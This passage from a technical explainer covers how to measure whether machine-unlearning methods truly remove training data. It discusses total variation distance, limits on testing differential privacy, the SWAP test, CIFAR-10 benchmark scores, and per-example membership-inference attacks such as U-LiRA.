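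$$\text{TV}(P_X, N_X) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P_X}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{N_X(m)}{P_X(m)}\right)\right].$$

In the game with three photographs, 30% of the models drawn from $P_a$ are impossible under $N_a$ and contribute 1, while the other 70% are equally probable under both and contribute 0. The average is 0.30, as before. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, so about 385 sampled models are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many possible models there are.

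For a neural network, however, nobody can compute $P_X(m)$ or $N_X(m)$. The probability that training ends at a particular set of parameters is a sum over all the random choices that lead there. There are about $10^{35{,}659}$ possible orders for a single pass through 10,000 scans, before counting the random starting parameters.

Exact computation can be hard even when the probabilities are known. Suppose an adversary sees whether the model's confidence is high or low on each of 100 scans, and that the observations are independent, each with its own probabilities. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible patterns. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* that computing the exact distance between two such distributions is complete for #P, a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP. Other common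 measures of difference, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are easy to compute here because they can be calculated for each observation separately and then combined.

This result is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because an evaluator does not need the exact distance. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives an efficient way to approximate it for the same kind of distribution. The averaging formula also works, because the probability of any pattern is the product of 100 known numbers. The obstacle with a real network is that all 100 observations come from the same model, so they are generally not independent and their joint probabilities are unknown.

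### Testing a privacy guarantee from outside

An evaluator might give up on computing the distance and only try to check a developer's promise that it is small. Computer scientists have studied a similar question for differential privacy. An algorithm is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one record and any event $E$,

$$P(E) \le e^{\epsilon} P'(E) + \delta,$$

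where $P$ and $P'$ are the distributions of its output on the two databases. The guarantee is *pure* if $\delta = 0$ and *approximate* otherwise.

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, consider a tester who can run an algorithm on any database but cannot inspect the algorithm itself. The tester must accept algorithms that satisfy the privacy guarantee and reject those that violate it by more than a set margin, each with probability at least 2/3. They prove that no finite number of runs is enough to do this for pure differential privacy.

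The proof relies on rare outputs. Suppose one algorithm produces a strange output with probability $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$ on the first database and $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ on the second, which is consistent with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Another algorithm produces it with the same probability on the first database but only $4 \times 10^{-18}$ on the second, so its $\epsilon$ is about 20. In a million runs on each database, a tester would almost certainly never see the output and could not tell the algorithms apart. The same argument works for any larger number of runs if the output is made rare enough.

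This impossibility matters for certifying $\epsilon$, but it implies little about $Q$. The second algorithm's output distributions on the two databases have a total variation distance of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the best advantage from one output is negligible. $Q$ can be very close to 1 even if a rare event would expose someone completely.

The approximate version is closer to estimating $Q$, because with $\epsilon = 0$ the smallest valid $\delta$ is exactly the total variation distance. Gilbert and McMillan show that, for small $\epsilon$, a tester who knows nothing about the algorithm needs nearly $n$ runs for $n$ possible outputs, and at least on the order of $1/\text{margin}^2$ runs. A margin of 0.01 therefore requires at least roughly 10,000 runs, even if there are few outputs. If the developer supplies the claimed probability of every output, the tester needs only about $\sqrt{n}$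 runs for a fixed margin and does not have to trust the claim. But no developer can supply these probabilities for a neural network, and $\sqrt{n}$ is still about $10^{48}$ for the toy model with ten parameters.

Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a tester needs $r$ outputs from each database, and an algorithm violates its privacy guarantee by more than the margin on some pair of databases. An attacker who has $r$ outputs from one of the two can use the tester to work out which one produced them. The attacker runs the algorithm $r$ more times on the first database and gives both batches to the tester. If the original outputs also came from the first database, the batches have the same distribution and the tester will probably accept. If they came from the second, it will probably reject. A test that needs few outputs therefore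 provides an attack that needs few outputs on any algorithm that fails it. For unlearning, this means that a general test that needs few models could detect only failures that are fairly easy to exploit with the same number of models, though a real attacker often has just one.

These theorems apply to testing by observation alone. A developer can still *prove* a guarantee by analysing the algorithm, as the designers of certified removal methods do, and a test can still find particular violations. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), two databases and a set of outputs that break the inequality are enough to show that an algorithm is not differentially private. However, *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that no procedure can reliably detect every failure of pure differential privacy,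 so a test that finds no violation does not prove that the algorithm satisfies it.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

The average total variation distance is the *statistical* supremum, the best advantage of any adversary with unlimited computing power. $Q$ uses the *computational* supremum, which counts only efficient adversaries and may be lower. The statistical supremum can be near 1 while the computational one is near 0, as in the earlier example of a method that hides an encrypted list of forgotten data in the model.

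Suppose the hospital's unlearning method first retrains the model on the retain set, so that its behaviour does not depend on the 100 forgotten scans. The method then lists the scans' identification numbers in increasing order, using 14 bits for each and 1,400 bits in total. It encrypts the list with a random 128-bit key, stores the result in parameters that have no effect on the outputs, and deletes the key. The adversary can read all the parameters and knows exactly how the method works, but does not know the key.

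An unbounded adversary calls the oracle until it has all 100 scans in the hidden set. It then decrypts the stored bits with each of the $2^{128}$ possible keys and checks whether any result lists those scans. If the scans came from the forget set, the right key produces their list. If they came from the test set, the chance that some wrong key produces their list is about $2^{128}/2^{1400}$, which is effectively zero. The adversary is practically always right, so the statistical version of $Q$ is about 0.

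An efficient adversary can't try that many keys, because the search would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. If the cipher is secure, the stored bits look random to any efficient adversary, and the rest of the model comes from retraining. The computational $Q$ is therefore about 1.

This works only if the key is shorter than the list. If the method used 1,400 random key bits, one for each bit of the list, every possible list would be equally compatible with the stored bits. Even an unbounded adversary would learn nothing, and both versions of $Q$ would be 1.

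Berman and colleagues rederive a result that goes back to the computer scientist Oded Goldreich. If two distributions are easy to sample from and far apart, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them, then *one-way functions* exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they are enough to build secure ciphers. Large gaps between the two suprema are therefore possible only if this kind of cryptography is possible. The theorem does not settle whether an ordinary method such as fine-tuning ever produces such a gap by accident.

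The appropriate supremum depends on how long the data must stay secret. The computational version is reasonable for a model that a developer will run privately for a year and then delete. But if the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and a future weakness in the cipher would expose the list of forgotten patients even if the computational $Q$ is high.

### What "efficient" means for one dataset

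The definition of an efficient adversary is also hard to apply to a single dataset. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. This describes how running time changes as the input grows, but the hospital has only one dataset, with 10,100 scans.

For a fixed dataset and model size, there are finitely many possible models and sets $X$, so a table could in principle list the best answer for every combination. The table would be far too large to build, but its size is fixed, so looking up an answer counts as polynomial time. Even the encrypted list would offer no protection, because the table could contain the right answer for every possible set of stored bits. Read literally, the restriction to efficient adversaries excludes nothing here, and the computational supremum equals the statistical one.

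Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, use a definition that avoids this problem in theory. They call a method *computational unlearning* if no efficient adversary can distinguish its models from retrained ones with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined relative to a security parameter that can grow without limit, like the length of a key in cryptography. Their experiments, however, use one network design, ResNet-18, and one dataset, CIFAR-10. Their attacks distinguished retrained models from models produced by each of the four unlearning methods they tested. Results at one size cannot settle a question about unlimited growth, but they do show that the methods fail at the size tested.

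For a single dataset, it makes more sense to set specific limits, such as $2^{80}$ computer operations and a program of at most a billion bits. Without the limit on program length, someone could do the long computation in advance and store the results in the program as a table. With both limits, "efficient" has a definite meaning again, and a strong enough cipher keeps the encrypted list safe from any adversary within them.

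Even with a budget, the supremum cannot be computed in practice. There are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, and testing one of them shows nothing about most of the others. The only practical way to bound all of them at once is a mathematical proof. For the encrypted list, the proof assumes that the cipher is secure. Nobody has such a proof for most methods of unlearning in deep networks.

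### What a working attack proves

An evaluator who cannot find the best adversary can still learn something from an ordinary one. Let $G$ be any attack that follows the rules of the game and that someone has actually run. It is efficient by any practical standard, so

$$\text{Adv}(G, U) \;\le\; \sup_{\text{efficient}} \text{Adv} \;\le\; \sup_{\text{all}} \text{Adv},$$

and therefore

$$Q(U) \le 1 - \text{Adv}(G, U).$$

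Any attack gives a lower bound on the best advantage and an upper bound on $Q$. This *one-sided rule* holds for both versions of $Q$. A better attack can only lower the bound on $Q$, so an evaluator who has tried several should use the one with the largest advantage. The attack must have no more access than the game allows. For example, an attack that reads the parameters does not give a valid bound on a black-box $Q$.

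The rule applies to the attack's true advantage, which the evaluator has to estimate. Suppose an attack is right in 620 of 1,000 independent rounds. Its estimated advantage is $2 \times 0.62 - 1 = 0.24$, which suggests that $Q$ is at most 0.76. The standard error of the advantage is about 0.031, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true advantage is about 0.19. The evaluator can report with 95% confidence that $Q$ is at most 0.81.

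Choosing the best of many attacks adds another error. If an evaluator tries 20 attacks that are no better than guessing for 1,000 rounds each, the highest measured advantage will be about 0.07 on average, assuming the attacks' errors are independent. The evaluator should therefore choose an attack on one set of rounds and measure its advantage on new ones.

Published values of $Q$ are usually one minus the advantage of the best attack the researchers tried, so they are estimates of an upper bound. Tu and colleagues measured a score of 0.587 for an ordinary classifier that had unlearned nothing, which shows how loose such a bound may be. They attribute the high score partly to the weakness of existing attacks. A stronger attack might also reverse the order of two methods, so one with a reported $Q$ of 0.9 is not necessarily better than one with 0.8.

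A failed attack gives almost no information about $Q$. If it is right in 510 of 1,000 rounds, its estimated advantage is 0.02, which is less than one standard error from zero. The evaluator can then conclude only that $Q$ is at most 1, which was already known.

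## Estimating the advantage from two swapped splits

Tu and colleagues use the cancellation between a split and its twin to estimate the advantage, in a method called the SWAP test. The evaluator uses one random split and the same split with the forget and test sets exchanged, instead of playing more than a thousand rounds with a new model each time.

### The procedure

1. Draw a random split $s = (R, F, T)$.
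2. Train a model on $R \cup F$, unlearn $F$, and run the attack $G$ on examples from both $F$ and $T$. Subtract the rate of "forgotten" answers on $T$ from the rate on $F$. The difference is $\text{Adv}_s$, the term that this split contributes to the full advantage.
3. Exchange the two sets to get $s' = (R, T, F)$. Train a new model on $R \cup T$, unlearn $T$, and run the same attack. $T$ is now the forget set, so $\text{Adv}_{s'}$ is the rate on $T$ minus the rate on $F$.
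4. Average the two differences and drop the sign:

$$\overline{\text{Adv}}_{\{s,s'\}}(G, U) = \frac{|\text{Adv}_s(G,U) + \text{Adv}_{s'}(G,U)|}{2}.$$

The hospital would train once on its 9,900 retained scans plus the 100 forgotten ones, and once on the same 9,900 plus the 100 previously unseen scans. Every split has exactly one swapped counterpart, so averaging over all pairs before dropping the sign gives the full advantage. One random pair therefore gives an unbiased estimate of it for an attack chosen in advance.

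The adversary's advantage against retraining stays at zero because both splits have the same retain set, so the attack's biases cancel as they do in the full average.

The evaluator must use the same frozen attack on both splits. An attack that has memorised which examples belong to $F$ scores +1 on the first split and −1 on the second, so the scores cancel. If the evaluator lets the attack memorise the new labels before step 3, it scores +1 on both splits, and even retraining appears to leak everything.

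### Why the second split must be the twin

Drawing the two splits independently would take the same amount of training as swapping them, but Tu and colleagues prove that some adversary would then have an advantage of 1 against every unlearning method, including retraining. The adversary uses a lookup table that labels examples in both forget sets "forgotten" and examples in both test sets "never seen". It calls the oracle until it receives an example in the table, then answers with that example's label. This answer is always correct, even though the adversary never uses the model.

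The proof requires enough overlap for the adversary to find a listed example in reasonable time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the forget set is an eleventh of the dataset. On average, one in eleven of its examples is also in the second forget set, so the adversary needs about eleven calls.

Limiting it to one call hardly helps. A fuller table can also list examples that are in the forget or test set of only one split. It fails only for examples that change sides, since no fixed answer is right for them both times. Let $k$ be the size of the forget set, $c$ the number of examples that move from the first forget set to the second test set, and $d$ the number that move the other way. The best table then has an advantage of

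$$1 - \frac{c + d}{2k}.$$

For two random splits with $\alpha = 0.1$, $c$ and $d$ are each about $k/11$, and the advantage is about 0.91. In a swapped pair, every example changes sides, so $c = d = k$ and the advantage is 0.

No evaluator would knowingly use such a table, but Tu and colleagues warn that an attack trained on only a few splits could learn something similar.

Swapping does not protect against an adversary that knows the pair and examines the model. Suppose again that the model is confident about forgotten examples with probability 0.8 and about unseen ones with probability 0.4, independently for each example. A one-query adversary should have an advantage of 0.40. But if it knows that the forget set is one of two sets of 100 scans, it can count the model's confident outputs on each. The forgotten set will have about 80 and the other about 40, so the adversary can be almost certain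 which split it faces, and one call to the oracle then reveals the hidden bit. Its advantage on this pair is nearly 1. The evaluator should therefore choose the attack before drawing the pair, as with any other estimate of a fixed adversary's advantage.

### Six examples worked in full

Tu and colleagues demonstrate the test on the six examples A to F. An attack gives each example a score for how likely it is to be forgotten, and answers "forgotten" if the score is at least 0.5. They compare retraining with two imaginary unlearning methods. One leaves the scores of forgotten examples 0.1 too high, and the other leaves them 0.2 too high. Unseen examples keep the score they have under retraining.

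| Example | Retrained or unseen | Forgotten, raised by 0.1 | Forgotten, raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The evaluator first has the model unlearn A, B and C, then swaps the forget and test sets and has it unlearn D, E and F. Each difference below is the rate at which the adversary answers "forgotten" on the forget set minus the rate on the test set.

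| Method | A, B, C forgotten | D, E, F forgotten | Advantage | One minus advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Raised by 0.1 | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Raised by 0.2 | 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The result is the same however the six examples are divided into equal halves. Each example is in the forget set exactly once, and if its label is the same whether it is forgotten or unseen, its contributions cancel. An example adds 1/6 if its label changes from "never seen" when it is unseen to "forgotten" when it is forgotten. The smaller rise changes only B's label, and the larger one changes the labels of both B and C.

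Subtracting the retrained model's attack accuracy from the unlearned model's would be a simpler correction, but it can miss faulty unlearning. It works when the forget set is A, B and C, where the three accuracies are 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6. When the forget set is D, E and F, all three are 4/6, so both faulty methods look perfect.

### The best adversary against the same example

The values 5/6 and 2/3 come from one attack with one cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.35, each rise flips only C, and both methods score 5/6.

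A better adversary has the six retrained scores written into its code and uses them instead of a common cutoff. When it receives an example, it computes the score from the unlearned model and compares it with the stored one. It concludes that the example was forgotten if the score has risen, and that it was never seen otherwise. This is right every time for both methods, so the supremum of the advantage is 1 and the true $Q$ is 0 for both. The same adversary has an advantage of 0 against retraining, because no score ever rises there.

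The paper presents 5/6 and 2/3 as the methods' unlearning quality, but they are only upper bounds on it. The bounds rank the methods sensibly, by how far the scores moved, but the best adversary can detect any rise equally well, even one of 0.001.

Small rises are harder to detect in real training because scores vary between runs. If each retrained score followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rise of 0.1 would give a total variation distance of about 0.38, and a rise of 0.2 would give about 0.68. The best one-query adversary that knew these distributions would lower the methods' $Q$ to about 0.62 and 0.32, respectively. An evaluator who used only the common cutoff could miss much of that advantage.

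### Results on CIFAR-10

Tu and colleagues tested eight treatments of image classifiers. Besides retraining and doing nothing, these were:

- NegGrad, which increases the model's error on the forget set.
- Fine-tuning the final layer, and retraining only the final layer.
- Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the parameters, scaled by how much the retained data depend on them.
- SalUn and SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which both change selected parameters. SSD shrinks those that matter much more to the forget set than to other data.

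Their four attacks were all black-box and one-query. One used shadow models, for which the evaluators set aside half of the data. The other three relied on whether the model classified the example correctly, the probability it gave the correct label, and a version of entropy that takes the correct label into account. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The reported score is one minus the advantage of the strongest attack.

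The main experiment varied the privacy budget, the $\epsilon$ of differentially private training, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A larger budget means a weaker guarantee, and infinity means ordinary training. Budgets this large leave the theorem on certified removal with almost nothing to guarantee, so the table is more useful for comparing methods. The preprint gives these scores for six of the treatments, listed here from best to worst under ordinary training:

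| Treatment | $\epsilon = 50$ | $\epsilon = 150$ | $\epsilon = 600$ | $\epsilon = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.942 | 0.709 |
| NegGrad | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.628 |
| None | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.932 | 0.587 |
| Retrain final layer | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.576 |
| Fine-tune final layer | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.939 | 0.574 |
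| *Accuracy of original model* | 0.485 | 0.520 | 0.571 | 0.660 |

Retraining has a score close to 1 in every column, as the theory requires. Its shortfall of up to 0.007 comes from the finite number of models and examples, so differences of that size between other methods mean little. Every other score falls as the budget grows, but the large drop in the last column could also come from the ordinary classifiers' smaller network (ResNet-20 instead of ResNet-18) or different optimizer.

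Tu and colleagues also tried a certified removal method on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. As $\epsilon$ fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the measured advantage fell from 0.010 to 0.003, compared with 0.002 for retraining. The trend is as expected, but the table has no result for a model that unlearned nothing. Linear classifiers may memorise so little that the attacks would have failed on that model too.

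#### A score of 0.587 for doing nothing

An untouched ordinary classifier scored 0.587, so the best attack had an advantage of 0.413, which means the attack was right about 71% of the time in a balanced test. For these attacks and this classifier, the useful part of the scale runs from 0.587 to about 1.

NegGrad, which scored 0.628, reduced the advantage from 0.413 to 0.372, or by a tenth. Fisher forgetting reduced it to 0.291, or by about 30%. The two final-layer methods scored slightly below doing nothing. A reader given only "unlearning quality 0.628" could easily think that most of the influence is gone.

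Much of the 0.413 probably comes from ordinary overfitting. The attack that checks whether the model is correct has an advantage equal to the model's accuracy on the forget set minus its accuracy on the test set. For a classifier that is always right on its training photographs and 66% accurate on new ones, this is 0.34. The original classifiers did this poorly on new photographs because the experiment left only about 30% of the full dataset for training. With all the data and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the photographs), Tu and colleagues reached 91.13% accuracy. The same attack would then have an advantage of at most about 0.09, so a developer who did nothing could score 0.91 against it. Improving a model's accuracy may therefore raise its score without any unlearning.

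#### Is the ranking stable?

Tu and colleagues say that the ranking of methods is consistent across privacy budgets. The table supports this only for retraining, which always ranks first. NegGrad beats Fisher forgetting at all three finite budgets but loses by 0.081 under ordinary training, where the budget is infinite. Doing nothing is last or tied for last at the finite budgets but beats both final-layer methods under ordinary training, though only by 0.011 to 0.013, which may well be chance.

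They make the more cautious claim that rankings stay "mostly consistent" when other settings change. The claim holds best when the network changes. With ResNet-44, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, the order is always SSD, Fisher forgetting, SalUn and NegGrad, followed by the two final-layer methods, which are practically tied. But when the share of training data to forget rises from 0.1 to 0.4, SSD drops from first to third among the approximate methods, and its score falls from 0.944 to 0.837. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Fisher forgetting drops to fourth with a score of 0.606. On MNIST, all six approximate methods score between 0.976 and 0.998, so there is little difference between them to rank.

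The authors suggest that developers could use small experiments to predict results on the full dataset. The top three methods ranked in the same order on a tenth of the dataset as on all of it, but some scores changed a lot, with fine-tuning the final layer going from 0.131 to 0.634. A small experiment may therefore help developers choose a method, but they would still need to measure its score on the full dataset.

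Scores also differ between experiments with the same stated settings. For CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, $\alpha = 0.1$ and ordinary training, Fisher forgetting scores 0.709 in the experiment on budget, 0.791 in the experiment on dataset size and 0.904 in the experiment on the share to forget. The last two scores have standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.046, so random variation within each experiment does not easily explain the gap, but unstated differences in tuning might. The scores for SSD and SalUn, which appear in only two of these experiments, are much more consistent.

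#### Comparison with AUC and interclass confusion

Tu and colleagues argue that their score is better than two alternatives, one minus the attack's AUC and the *interclass confusion test*. They expect a good score to fall as the privacy budget grows and to keep methods in the same order. The AUC score does neither. For NegGrad it rises from 0.476 to 0.482 between budgets of 50 and 150, then falls to 0.466 at 600. Fisher forgetting is ahead of NegGrad by 0.002 at 150 and behind it by 0.003 at 600. These gaps are small enough to be noise, though, and the same two methods change places by a much larger margin in Tu and colleagues' own score. A more serious weakness of the AUC score is that it does not always rank retraining best.

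In the interclass confusion test, the evaluator picks two classes, swaps the labels of half the examples in each, trains on the result, and then asks the method to unlearn the mislabelled examples. The score is one minus the confusion between the two classes that remains. Here are some of the results:

| Treatment | $\epsilon = 50$ | $\epsilon = 150$ | $\epsilon = 600$ | $\epsilon = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
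| Retraining | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.344 |
| NegGrad | 0.925 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.180 |
| None | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.005 |

These scores do not fall steadily either, and NegGrad and Fisher forgetting again change places. Under ordinary training, though, the test separates doing nothing from retraining far more clearly than the SWAP score does. Doing nothing scores 0.005 and retraining scores 0.975 on this test, compared with 0.587 and 0.993 on the SWAP score. The gap is wider because the test plants errors that are easy to detect. A method might remove those errors and still leave ordinary examples exposed, so the test is a useful check for complete failure but does not measure the privacy of correctly labelled data.

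### How uncertain is the estimate?

The swap should reduce random variation, because it cancels differences in difficulty between the two sets. Tu and colleagues compared swapped pairs with pairs of random splits, using four sets of random seeds. The standard deviation of the score was lower with swapped pairs for all four unlearning methods: 0.015 versus 0.027 for retraining the final layer, 0.015 versus 0.029 for fine-tuning it, 0.020 versus 0.032 for Fisher forgetting, and 0.008 versus 0.012 for NegGrad. Four values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so none of these differences would be convincing without the others.

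Testing many examples on one model does not give many independent results. If training happens to produce a model that memorises unusually well, the attack does better on all the examples together. In a simplified description, the standard error of the advantage is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}},$$

where $M$ is the number of independently trained models, $n$ is the number of examples tested from each set, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the advantage between training runs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to individual examples, which is at most 0.5. With one model and 10,000 examples from each set, an evaluator who ignored $\tau$ would report an error of at most 0.007. If $\tau$ is 0.05, the real error is about 0.05. More examples would not reduce it, but ten models would bring it down to about 0.016.

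The models must come from different training runs, because repeating only the unlearning step from the same trained model misses the variation from training. Lanyon (2025) describes a single training seed as common practice and recommends several. For five unlearning methods, the paper compares eleven unlearning runs from one trained model with one unlearning run from each of eleven separately trained models. Tu and colleagues average three models per split, which is better than one but still few.

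In practice, an evaluator can repeat the whole SWAP test on several random pairs and treat each pair as one observation. Suppose five pairs give signed advantages of 0.10, 0.14, 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.12 and the standard error is about 0.013. With only five observations, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.092, so the evaluator can report that $Q$ is at most about 0.91.

The evaluator should average the signed estimates from all pairs before taking the absolute value. If an attack has no real advantage and the estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, their absolute values average 0.024. Taking absolute values first would therefore give even retraining a score of about 0.976 instead of 1, however many pairs the evaluator used.

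This takes a lot of computation even for small classifiers. Tu and colleagues needed about six days on four GPUs to compare swapped with random splits, and about four days for the privacy budgets.

### Choosing the attack without inflating its advantage

If the evaluator tries every cutoff for a single attack and keeps the best, luck can inflate the measured advantage, just as it does when the evaluator keeps the best of several attacks.

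Suppose an attack's scores are pure noise, and the evaluator has 100 forgotten and 100 unseen examples. Some cutoff will separate the two groups slightly by chance. The largest difference in rates over all cutoffs averages about 0.12, although the true advantage is zero. With 1,000 examples in each group, the average is still about 0.04. Trying several attacks, each with its own best cutoff, raises these averages.

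The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the attack and cutoff on one swapped pair, then measuring the advantage on other pairs with newly trained models, without changing either. Choosing on $s$ and measuring on $s'$ is not a proper substitute, because $s'$ contains the same examples with the forget and test labels reversed. An attack that has partly memorised the first set of labels will do worse than chance on the second, which can hide a real advantage.

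Choosing an attack on the same data used to score it makes $Q$ look too low, while a weak attack leaves $Q$ too high, and the two errors may not cancel. Scoring the chosen attack on new data removes the first error, but only a stronger attack can reduce the second.

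## Choosing attacks strong enough to stand in for the best adversary

Two attacks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unlearning method. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, ran two attacks on image classifiers trained with SalUn to forget randomly chosen photographs. One attack was right 51.87% of the time and the other 92.38%, giving advantages of 0.04 and 0.85. An evaluator who ran only the first would report a $Q$ of about 0.96, although the second shows that $Q$ is at most about 0.15.

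### One rule for all examples or one for each

A *population attack* applies the same decision rule to every example. The rule may be a cutoff on the probability of the correct label, or a classifier that the evaluator trains on outputs pooled from many examples. At least three of the four attacks that Tu and colleagues use to compute their scores are population attacks.

Population attacks are weak because examples differ in difficulty. A model may be more confident about a clear photograph it never trained on than about a blurred one it did. A *per-example attack* instead compares the model's confidence on a photograph with what is normal for that photograph, both among models that have unlearned it and among models that never trained on it.

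The leading attack of this type for ordinary membership inference is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) adapted it to unlearning, in what the paper describes as the first study of unlearning privacy with strong attacks. Hayes and colleagues developed a similar adaptation called U-LiRA. For one example $x$ with correct label $y$, it works as follows:

1. Train many shadow models on random datasets that include $x$, and have each one unlearn a forget set that contains $x$. Record each model's score on $x$.
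2. Take equally many shadow models that never trained on $x$, and record their scores too.
3. Fit a Gaussian (normal) distribution to each set of scores. Call the first $\mathcal{N}(\mu_F, \sigma_F^2)$ and the second $\mathcal{N}(\mu_T, \sigma_T^2)$.
4. Compute the score $o$ of the model under test on $x$, and compare the two densities at that point:

$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_F, \sigma_F^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_F, \sigma_F^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_T, \sigma_T^2)}.$$

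5. Answer "forgotten" if $p > 1/2$, which is the same as a likelihood ratio above 1.

The score is the log-odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives it. Trained models often give probabilities very close to 1, and the log-odds spread these out. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

The models in step 2 should also have gone through unlearning, with other examples as the forget set. Hayes and colleagues' pseudocode uses retrained models here, but their experiments use models that unlearned other examples. Using unlearned models fits the unlearning game better, because the model under test has always gone through the unlearning method, whichever set the example comes from.

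### How much a single cutoff loses

Suppose a scan's score has a standard deviation of 1 between training runs, with a mean of 2 if the model never saw the scan and 4 if the model forgot it. The model under test gives the correct label a probability of 0.97, so the score is 3.48. The density at that score is 2.6 times as high under the "forgotten" distribution, so $p$ is 0.72 and the attack classifies the scan as "forgotten".

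With equal standard deviations, the best rule for this scan is a cutoff halfway between the means, at 3. The score is above 3 with probability 0.84 if the model forgot the scan and 0.16 if it never saw it, so the advantage is 0.68. In general, if unlearning leaves a shift of $d$ standard deviations, the best advantage from one score is

$$\text{Adv} = 2\Phi(d/2) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

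Now suppose that every scan has the same shift of 2, but the mean score varies across scans with variance 24 because some scans are harder than others for any model. An attack with one global cutoff applies it to the pooled scores, which have variance $24 + 1 = 25$ and standard deviation 5. The shift of 2 is then only 0.4 standard deviations, so the best advantage is $2\Phi(0.2) - 1 = 0.16$.

The model and the score are the same in both cases. The per-example rule is right 84% of the time, so an evaluator using it would put $Q$ at no more than 0.32. The global cutoff is right 58% of the time, which would give an upper bound of 0.84.

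A global cutoff does even worse if unlearning overshoots on some examples. Hayes and colleagues observed that continued unlearning can make the model's error on an example so large that the example becomes identifiable again. If half the scans shift up by 2 and half down by 2, the best single cutoff has an advantage of about 0.02. The per-example rule still has an advantage of 0.68 because it uses shadow models to estimate the direction of each scan's shift.

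### Where U-LiRA falls short of the optimal test

The optimal test compares how probable the whole model is in each of the two situations. U-LiRA approximates this test in several steps, each of which can lose some of the advantage.

The attack uses only one number from the model, its score on the example in question. It therefore misses any trace that unlearning leaves in the other class probabilities, in the outputs for similar images or in the parameters.

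The attack also estimates each distribution from a limited number of shadow models. Suppose there are 128 of each kind and the standard deviation is known to be 1. Estimation error hardly matters for a shift of 2, but for a shift of 0.1 the estimated difference between the means has a standard error of 0.125, which is larger than the shift. The attack then gets the direction of the shift wrong for about a fifth of the examples, and its advantage falls from 0.04 to about 0.02.

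A Gaussian fit can badly underestimate the advantage. Hayes and colleagues built an artificial case in which the forgotten scores have two peaks but almost the same mean and variance as the unseen scores. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. When they replaced the Gaussians with kernel density estimates, which follow the shape of the data, accuracy rose to nearly 80% and the advantage rose from about 0.16 to nearly 0.60. For one real CIFAR-10 photograph with skewed scores, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. Hayes and colleagues add that anyone can easily give a model's outputs a two-peaked shape without retraining it. A developer could therefore defeat the Gaussian version without removing anything, so an evaluator should plot the shadow scores before trusting the fit.

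#### Combining many queries

U-LiRA tests one example at a time, so it cannot reliably detect a faint trace spread across all of them. If unlearning leaves a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations on each example, the best advantage from one example is $2\Phi(0.05) - 1 = 0.04$.

An adversary with $n$ examples from the same set can subtract the halfway point from each score and add up the results. The total shift is $0.1n$ and the sum of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, so the shift is $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. With 100 examples, the shift is 1 standard deviation and the advantage is $2\Phi(0.5) - 1 = 0.38$. With 400 examples, the shift is 2 standard deviations and the advantage is 0.68.

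Scores from one model are rarely fully independent, and even a small correlation can noticeably reduce the advantage. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.01, the advantage from 100 examples falls from 0.38 to 0.28, and it cannot exceed 0.38 however many examples the adversary uses.

An evaluator who has already run U-LiRA can test for this with little extra computation by summing the log-likelihood ratios over the whole set. Because of the correlation, they should use separate shadow models to choose the cutoff for the sum instead of assuming the cutoff is zero.

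### U-LiRA against a population attack

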